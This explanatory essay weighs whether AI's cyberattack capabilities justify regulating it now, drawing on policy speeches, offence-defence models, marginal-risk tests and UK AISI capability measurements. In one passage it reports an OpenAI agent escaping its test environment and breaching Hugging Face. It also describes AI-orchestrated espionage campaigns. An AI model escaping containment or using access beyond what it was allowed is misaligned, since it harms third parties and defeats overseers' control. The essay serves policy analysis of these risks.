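# Do the near-term cyber capabilities of AI justify regulating it now?

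## The argument and the counter-argument

The argument from cyber risk is that what AI can already do in cyberattacks, or will soon be able to do, is reason enough to regulate it now. Heads of government made this argument in the autumn of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, usually with a warning about misinformation. Critics replied that AI gave attackers little they did not already have, and that rules on AI would burden defenders more than criminals. The dispute has continued as the models have become far more capable.

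### How an attack works and where AI comes in

The *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the research for governments, describes a cyberattack as a series of stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker picks a target and looks for weak points. The attacker then prepares the means of attack and breaks in. Finally, the attacker keeps access long enough to achieve the goal, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

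Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that weakens its security. Code that uses the flaw is called an exploit. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a fix, or patch, and the owners of affected machines then need to install it before someone attacks them. A zero-day vulnerability is worse because the maker does not yet know about it and no patch exists. Many attacks need no software flaw. In phishing, an attacker uses a convincing message to persuade an employee to hand over a password. Malicious code, or malware, does harm once it is running on the victim's machine. Ransomware, the best-known kind, locks the victim's files until the victim pays.

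AI can help at most of these points. A model can draft the phishing message, write parts of the malware or search a program's code for flaws. In the early years, a person had to type each request and carry each answer to the next step. An agent, which is an AI model that uses tools over many steps with little human input, removes much of that work. The model's harness is the software that gives it those tools, a memory and a working loop. The same model can achieve much more in a good harness than in a chat window, so a claim about what a model can do means little unless the harness is known. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness called the move from manual prompting to agents the most critical structural shift of the past year. The witness gave the example of a group with suspected links to China, whose agent mapped its targets at Asian technology firms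 and switched between tools based on its own reasoning.

How people access a model also matters. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, mostly run on their developers' own computers, where the developers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and after that its developer can neither monitor it nor take it back. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and argues that Anthropic could find and stop the hackers only because they were using its proprietary model.

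Two measures recur throughout the dispute. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other tools available. Marginal risk is the risk that a particular model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. The two can differ. Suppose an open-weight model already lets a novice do what once took an expert, and a company then releases a closed model about equally good. AI's uplift to the novice is large, but the new release adds almost no marginal risk, and a rule that blocked it would prevent almost no harm.

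### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI gives attackers uplift, now or soon.
2. That uplift causes serious harm.
3. Some regulation of AI would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. Acting now beats waiting.

The clearest test of uplift is an experiment in which two similar groups attempt the same task, one with AI and one without. It is easier to test a model by itself, for instance on a cyber range (a simulated network where researchers can run attacks safely). Such tests show what the model can do, but not whether an attacker would gain much over the tools they already have. Threat reports, in which companies and agencies publish the malicious activity they have detected, cover real attackers, but only those who were detected. Forecasts also matter because the claim includes the words "or soon", and a model that offers little help today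 may have a more helpful successor within months.

Harm is harder to measure. Incident counts and financial losses are the natural evidence, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks may come from better detection as easily as from AI. In February 2026 they found strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in their operations, but could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Defenders also use the same models to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Supporting this premise therefore requires a figure for net harm, after subtracting the attacks that AI helped to prevent, and nobody counts those.

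The best evidence on the claim about regulation would be the record of rules already tried, but that record is short. One can instead ask how many attackers would lose access to a useful model, how soon they would find a substitute, and how often the safeguards would block someone doing honest security work. Roughly, a rule's benefit is the harm AI adds multiplied by the share of that harm the rule prevents. Its drawbacks are what developers spend on complying and any protection defenders lose. What counts as an "acceptable cost" therefore depends on the rule. A duty to tell the government the results of safety tests costs developers little, so modest uplift would justify it, but a power to block a model's release would require much more uplift.

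No experiment can settle when to regulate AI. The answer depends on how fast capabilities grow, how long a legislature takes to act, and how hard it is to undo a bad law. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. This explains much of the politics, because someone can believe every warning about hackers and still reject the conclusion.

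### How policymakers have put it

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, accepted that AI posed dangers but argued that it was too early to regulate it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October, he warned that criminals could exploit AI for "cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud" and child sexual abuse. He then said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead of a law, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

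Four days later the United States took a different course when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order wrote the cyber worry into its legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which was a large, general-purpose model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of the order's three examples was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The order is no longer in force, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

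Vice President Kamala Harris argued for legislation in a London speech on 1 November, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before", and of so much AI-made misinformation and disinformation that people cannot tell fact from fiction. She said developers would have to submit their safety test results to the government, and that Congress and the president should pass laws "swiftly". She said the companies' voluntary commitments were only a first step, because some firms choose profit over public safety when they lack strong oversight.

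*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, is the most widely endorsed text of that week and also the mildest. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it. It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. It describes understanding the risks, and the actions that would address them, as "especially urgent". On regulation, it calls for a proportionate and "pro-innovation" approach, and does not include the call for swift rules made in Harris's speech.

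All of these texts base the case for regulation on more than cyberattacks. Harris also listed bioweapons, faulty healthcare algorithms and wrongful imprisonment, and the executive order listed cyber operations alongside weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. The argument from cyber risk alone is therefore a reconstruction, and it is harder to make because one risk has to justify what the politicians justified with several. Adding misinformation does not help the argument much, because whether AI-made falsehoods have had the effects the speakers feared is a separate factual question with no bearing on how dangerous an AI-written exploit is.

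By 2026 the case had become more specific. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) describes a letter that the senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent to the director of national intelligence in November. Their central claim was that AI finds weaknesses and helps attackers use them faster than many organisations can respond. Even where a patch exists, they wrote, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises their October letter, which asked for federal standards, independent testing of advanced models, auditing, and AI for defence. While the speakers in 2023 had mostly described what AI might one day allow, Cantwell and Rounds cited incidents that had already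 happened, and half of what they asked for was help for defenders.

### Models, use and software

"Regulate AI" can mean different things, and much of the disagreement comes from not specifying which. A rule can apply to the model, setting out who must test it, who must be told the results, and whether the government may stop its release. Executive Order 14110 was a rule of this kind, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 also singles out models by their cyber capability, using a classified benchmark, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. In a British parliamentary debate that month, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker went further and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous frontier models.

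A rule can instead apply to how people use the model. Laws against hacking already do this, whatever tool the hacker uses. They fit less well when an AI agent hacks a system without being told to. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports on a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Because it covers developers, the bill would affect how models are made as well as how they are used.

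The last target for regulation is the software under attack, and rules for it need not mention AI. A US order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed the government to use its software purchasing to get suppliers to follow secure development practices. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, would go beyond government purchasing. He proposed shielding software firms from liability if they take certain basic precautions, such as using the current secure version of an open-source component, and holding them liable for the harm if they do not. The Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* reports his proposal and his fellow panellists' doubts. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University observed that many organisations would struggle even to list all the code running on their computers.

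The UK minister in the June debate replied that the government's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model before launch, and that basic security measures protect against much of the threat from such models. Two other ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), had written to company leaders in April in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*. They warned that new models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise, including finding weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them, and that companies had to change their response to the threat. If closing software flaws would prevent most of the harm, then the cyber threat is an argument for regulating software, and supporters of a rule on models have to show what it would add.

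### The counter-argument

Critics' strongest argument is that AI's attack capabilities are still limited, that criminals' existing tools are enough for most crime, and that rules on models hinder defenders without reaching criminals.

The fullest recent version of the counter-argument comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Their general view is that AI will behave like earlier powerful technologies. They first applied it to misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* and defended it in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have outperformed unaided humans for years and that anyone can download them, yet disaster did not follow. Defenders had the same tools and deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard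 part of defence. Governments have also misjudged such risks before. The United States once put export controls on encryption software for fear that criminals would use it to hide, but encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restricting model releases burdens companies whose products someone might misuse, and everyone who would have used those products well. Criminals can wait for open-weight models, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep the capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models next, and then access to hosted ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund resilience measures that work wherever an attack comes from: bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and AI-assisted security testing for the schools, hospitals and power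 grids that cannot afford their own.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that safeguards that make a model refuse cyber-related requests can hamper defenders, because honest and hostile requests often look alike. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, the internet-policy specialist Komaitis (2026) notes that governments have often overstated security threats to extend their control. He thinks the cyber threat from AI is real, and expects governments to use it for the same purpose.

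The claim that AI has limited cyber capabilities can become outdated. It was a fair summary when early threat reports found little uplift. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). No criminal was directing the agent, so the episode is little evidence about crime. But it made a careful international assessment of what AI could not do by itself out of date after about five months. Both sides should therefore date their claims about what AI can and cannot do.

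The point that existing tools suffice for most crime is stronger, but it answers only part of the worry. The 2025 espionage campaign used fairly unsophisticated open-source hacking tools, according to Just Security, but its pace was new. Komaitis argues that a shortage of human skill used to limit how many serious attacks anyone could mount, and that AI is removing that limit. If he is right, there could be far more attacks even if they are all of familiar kinds.

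The essay *AI Security Policy*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, objects to rules on models even though it accepts that existing models can already mount sophisticated attacks. It argues that policy should deal with the downstream effects instead, because skilled users will turn to open models whatever the rules. This seems the hardest part of the critics' case to answer, but it is weak on timing. If patches take weeks or months to install, a few months in which defenders have a new model and attackers do not could help defenders a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, since they count voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

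The first part of the critics' case is also in tension with the last. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, criminals will soon be able to do whatever the best closed model can do today, without anyone monitoring them. Critics therefore cannot claim for long both that the capability is limited and that it spreads too fast to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on the second claim. They accept that language models bring real improvements in finding vulnerabilities and that poorly defended hospitals and schools are at risk, and they want public money spent there before open models catch up.

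## Theoretical reasons for acting early or waiting

If criminals will soon have open-weight models as good as today's best closed ones, it matters a lot whether better tools for finding flaws help attackers or defenders more. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, and much of the theoretical argument about when to regulate AI depends on how AI will change it.

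### Why better tools can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders improve together. Take a piece of software with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender patches every flaw they find. On average, the attacker ends up with this many zero-days:

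A × (N − D) / N

That is the number of flaws the attacker found, times the share the defender missed.

Suppose the software has ten flaws and the two sides are equally good at finding them. If each side finds two, the attacker gets 1.6 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the attacker gets 2.5. At eight each, the average falls back to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, so even a very skilled attacker has few left to use.

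The formula makes some large simplifications. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but an attacker and a defender running the same AI model may well find the same flaws, which would help the defender. It also leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Programmers are adding code very fast. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber put the code-hosting site GitHub on pace for 14 billion code changes in 2026, 14 times as many as the year before.

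A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so it is unclear whether most software has passed the peak. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when defenders patch a flaw, attackers have rarely found it already. If that is still true, most software is well short of the peak and better tools will favour attackers for some time.

A rule that slows both sides equally stops the danger from growing if it takes effect before the peak, but stops it from shrinking if it takes effect afterward. In the ten-flaw example, a government that froze everyone's tools at five discoveries would keep the danger at its peak.

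### What tips the balance

The formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, but a software maker can publish a patch that half its customers never install. The table adapts the ten-flaw example to that case, counting every flaw the attacker has found and can still use.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if defenders patch half |
|---|---|---|
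| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this version of the formula, better bug-finding tools eventually reduce the attacker's total only if defenders patch more than half of the bugs they find. Some systems, such as a medical device whose maker has gone out of business, get no patches at all, so better bug-finding only increases the risk to their owners.

Which side gets a tool first also matters. If defenders have found eight of the ten flaws by the time attackers have found two, the attackers hold 0.4 zero-days on average. If attackers have found eight and defenders two, the attackers hold 6.4, sixteen times as many. This is the theoretical case for staged access, which means giving a model to selected defenders before, or instead of, the general public. It works only if the defenders use their head start to patch the flaws they find.

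The cost of each attempt may favour attackers. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) notes that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. A defender has to search everything they own, but an attacker can pick one target. If a thorough search cost $10,000 per program (an invented figure), a company with a thousand programs would pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker would pay $10,000 to search one. Defenders can narrow the gap by sharing costs, since a software maker that searches its product once protects every customer who installs the patch.

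Withers thinks AI had mostly helped defenders up to 2025, but he gives two more reasons why it may come to favour attackers. The first is that an agent able to run a whole attack would remove the need for the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that a sophisticated attack used to take. Withers sees that need as one reason why cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The second is that attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders. A criminal whose agent fails nine times out of ten can keep trying, but a hospital cannot let an unreliable AI system reconfigure its network.

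Defenders have advantages too. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. For instance, defenders design the network attackers must cross and can watch what happens on it, while attackers choose the target and the moment, and may need to succeed only once. Lohn lists 44 effects AI may have on the balance and on cyber conflict generally, and concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer". That seems right, if only because defenders differ so much. A big bank has staff watching its network around the clock and a small clinic has nobody, so the same model could make the bank safer and the clinic less safe.

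Forecasts of whether technology will favour offence or defence also have a poor record. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence in land warfare. A policy that depends on AI favouring one side may therefore rest on a wrong forecast. Faster patching is safer because it helps in every case in the table.

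### Marginal risk compared with what?

Even if AI as a whole favours attackers, a particular model may add little to what they already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test for the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

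Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to automated vulnerability detection in February 2024, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had access to other automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. Defenders could also use the same models. They stated that their judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Making these assumptions explicit is a strength of the test, because anyone who disputes the judgment today can challenge them directly.

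The choice of baseline can make the test misleading. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk climbs. Suppose each release raises expected losses by 10% over the previous one, and regulators approve each because 10% is small. After ten releases, expected losses are about 2.6 times what they were at the start, even though regulators only ever approved increases of 10%.

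*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen AI organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework set limits on this, promising to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same even with these limits, because criminals may not know about the rival's model or may find it harder to use, and two models together may help them more than either one alone. They also argue that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

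Waiting is riskier when developers release model weights openly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the accumulated risk turns out to be too high.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to block one release should compare that model with what attackers can already get, because blocking it cannot take older models away. A legislature deciding whether AI has made cyberattacks dangerous enough to need new law should compare today's world with one without AI. Critics who use the regulator's baseline to answer the legislature's question will nearly always find that the latest model changes little. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by citing everything AI has added since 2022 as a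 reason to block a single model that adds almost nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Losses that fall on other people

When criminals break into a hospital's computers through a software flaw, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The software's maker may lose some reputation, and the developer of the AI model that found the flaw may lose nothing. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little to prevent it. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, makes this argument about AI developers, who face strong pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Resilient Cyber makes the same argument about software makers,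 whose market rewards new features over security.

NotPetya, malware that first hit Ukrainian businesses in 2017 and then spread around the world, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to Withers.

The externality argument is a good reason not to expect the market to fix the problem if governments wait, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to regulate. Software makers were leaving their customers exposed long before ChatGPT, and they are often the ones who could remove a flaw most cheaply. The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes whoever could have prevented the loss pay for it. Withers wants clearer federal rules on reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from frontier AI. But liability works badly if the victim cannot find out which model the attacker used, or if the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. In those cases, the argument for setting rules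 in advance is stronger.

AI models also have positive externalities. A model that finds flaws in free software protects millions of people who never pay the model's developer. If a rule keeps such a model off the market, the loss to society is therefore larger than the developer's lost sales. A government that counts only the harms to outsiders will regulate too much.

### Releases that nobody can undo

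Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even if the developer stops distributing it, people who already have copies can pass them on. Waiting before making an irreversible decision is valuable because later evidence may show that the decision would have been a mistake.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model would be worth $100 million to its users in its first year, but there is a 10% chance that it would also help criminals do $2 billion of damage over the same year. A year of restricted testing would reveal whether it would. Releasing the weights now would gain users $100 million but cause an expected $200 million of damage, so it is better to wait. If the developer instead hosted the model and could shut off the abuse within a month, the expected damage would fall to about $17 million, assuming it is spread evenly over the year, and it would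 be better to release the model now. Irreversibility therefore supports much more caution about open weights than about hosted models.

This argument is much weaker if another developer is about to release an equally good open model, because the delay then gains only a little time. The harm from a released model may also fade. Once defenders have used the model to find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software, criminals using the same model will find few new ones. But the harm is permanent for people whose systems never get patched.

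### The resilience view

Laws can also be hard to undo, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences than restrict models. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines resilience as action taken now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments later. This is a case for acting early to strengthen hospitals, software and networks. A hospital that learns to patch its software faster benefits even if AI-enabled attacks never get worse.

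Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on safeguards inside the model, mainly because harm depends on context the model does not have. A phishing campaign involves reading public profiles, choosing targets and writing persuasive emails, none of which is malicious in itself. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and safeguards strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the marketer. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems, where developers have decades of experience defending against human attackers.

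They also reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they expect to concentrate the market and weaken defenders. In a passage from their 2026 essay quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they say that "extraordinary" interventions tend to restrict people because of anticipated harms, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. A ban on releasing a model would fit that description fairly well, but a duty to report test results would hardly fit it.

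The point about context is stronger for phishing than for break-ins. A request to get into a particular company's network is more suspicious than a request for an email, although a security tester hired by that company would make the same request. Developers can also get some of the missing context by monitoring an account's activity over time. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign on its own systems.

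A more practical problem is that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If the funding never arrives, legislators will be choosing between an imperfect rule on models and doing nothing, and the resilience view is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing.

### A timing calculation

A simple formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let L be the loss from a major attack, p the chance of such an attack in a given year, e the share of the expected loss that a rule would avert, and C the rule's yearly cost, including any protection that defenders lose. Acting now pays if

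e × p × L > C

Suppose a major cyberattack would cause $10 billion in losses (L), roughly the size of NotPetya, and has a 5% chance of happening each year (p). Suppose also that a rule would avert 20% of the expected losses (e) and cost $150 million a year (C). Apart from L, these numbers are invented. The rule would avert $100 million of expected losses a year, less than it costs, so waiting is better. If AI doubles p to 10%, the rule would avert $200 million a year, and acting is better. The rule breaks even when p is 7.5%.

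The result is just as sensitive to e. Suppose p has risen to 10%, but most attackers respond to the rule by switching to open-weight models, so e is only 5%. The rule then averts $50 million, so waiting is again the better choice. Much of the dispute between Kapoor and Narayanan and their opponents seems to be about e rather than p.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to basing AI policy on calculations like these. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that good probability estimates come either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model of the situation, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. The objection is strongest against estimates of catastrophes that have never happened. Cyberattacks have happened many times, so there is some basis for estimating p and L, but estimates of how AI affects p, and how an untried rule would affect e,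 are much closer to guesswork.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. The method breaks the risk into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI and the risk if all of them use it fully, then subtract the first from the second. A legislature would learn more from even rough estimates of this sort than from a single number for "AI cyber risk".

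### Slow laws and fast technology

The formula assumes that a government can bring in a rule in the same year that it becomes worthwhile. Legislatures take much longer. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it "takes 2-3 years to develop", since the technology would probably look entirely different by then. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Burlison wanted to find out where existing laws fall short before considering new ones.

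The arithmetic supports his argument, at least on capability. If the length of cyber task that a model can complete doubles every 8 months, it will grow 8-fold over the 24 months it takes to pass a law. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold. Over three years, the same rates give about 23-fold and 200-fold growth. A law that named particular models or set a fixed score on a particular test would be badly out of date on the day it took effect.

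An 8-fold rise in a test result does not mean an 8-fold rise in harm, though. Risk can grow faster than scores. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that a score capped at 100% may hide large differences in what a model can achieve. If an attack needs 20 consecutive steps to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, the model completes it about 82% of the time. A nine-point gain on a test of single steps can therefore make the whole attack nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

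Risk can also grow more slowly than AI's cyber capabilities, because criminals still have to choose victims and collect the money, and defenders are improving too. Withers observed in 2025 that AI did better in controlled cyber tests than in real operations.

Fogelson and colleagues also show why the choice of measure matters for policy. On a measure with a ceiling, cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones. If criminals need only a convincing email or an exploit for a well-known flaw, cheap models will soon be good enough, and a rule on frontier models will delay criminals only briefly. If they need to find flaws that well-equipped defenders have missed, the best model may keep its advantage, and the rule could matter for much longer.

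The delay that Burlison described is also an argument for starting early. If p in the invented example doubles every year, from 5% to 10% to 20%, the rule would lose $50 million in the first year, gain $50 million in the second and gain $250 million in the third. If Congress needs two years to put the rule in force and starts at once, the rule will be in force for the third year. If Congress waits to start until the second year, when the rule would first pay for itself, the rule will not be in force in the third year and the country will be $250 million worse off. Waiting for a major attack before starting could cost even more.

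*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists to start building the institutions to oversee it, because building them will take years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument applies to cyber risk even if AI never becomes transformative, because a government needs time to hire people who can test a model's hacking ability, whatever it later decides to do with the results.

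Starting early is also risky, because if p stays at 5%, the early rule loses $50 million a year for as long as it lasts. A legislature can reduce that risk by passing a law that takes full effect only when tests or incidents cross some threshold, and that lets an agency update the technical details. Such a law answers much of Burlison's objection, but it relies on the agency having good tests and on the threshold corresponding to real harm. Resilience spending faces a similar delay, since a hospital may need years to replace equipment it can no longer patch.

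## Tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks

A law that takes effect at a threshold works only if someone can test whether a model is dangerous. Much of the public evidence on whether this is possible comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone fairly new to security work. By late 2025 they completed 50%. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually need more than ten years of experience. A policymaker who relied on these figures in December 2026 would badly underestimate the best models.

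### How AISI measures a time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which tasks the testers chose. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long human experts need to do the task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. To establish how long each task takes an expert, the researchers timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They run each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so the cap limits how much the model can read and write while it works. From the model's success rates, the researchers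 estimate the task length, in expert time, at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means that in AISI's setup, it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model may take more or less time than the expert. The figure also averages over very uneven abilities, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly but easily do some that people find hard.

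An 80% threshold is stricter than many attackers need. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a longer task has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This helps an attacker who can retry cheaply without being noticed, but it is much less useful to one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

To estimate the pace of progress, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

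H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared. Starting from 16 minutes, the task length would reach about 45 minutes after one year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. After two years it would reach just over two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second.

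Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. At the faster rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would have grown to about 45 minutes in the seven months after its release. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. The comparison is a little unfair because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, but AISI found the same break from the trend using only the best models. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

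The 4.7-month estimate rests on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering tests of METR, a research non-profit. METR uses different tasks, so AISI's choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the fast growth. Neither number is a forecast, and AISI's own estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months.

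### When models run out of hard tasks

To find a model's time horizon, testers need some tasks that the model fails. If it succeeds at everything up to 12 hours, its horizon could be 15 hours or 150, and testers cannot tell which. AISI now has this problem, because the longest task in its narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks under the token cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

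AISI keeps the cap and a simple harness partly so that models fail often enough to give a measurable horizon. Both choices make the models look weaker than they are. In earlier work for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by improving its harness. AISI's best harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an ordinary one needed. An attacker willing to spend weeks improving a harness could therefore get more from a model than its published time horizon suggests.

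The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also weak. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. If its experts were slow, a task listed at 12 hours might take a better expert six. If every listed time were twice the true one, each horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same, and models would reach any given horizon only one doubling time later. An error that affected only the long tasks would matter more, because it would change the doubling time itself.

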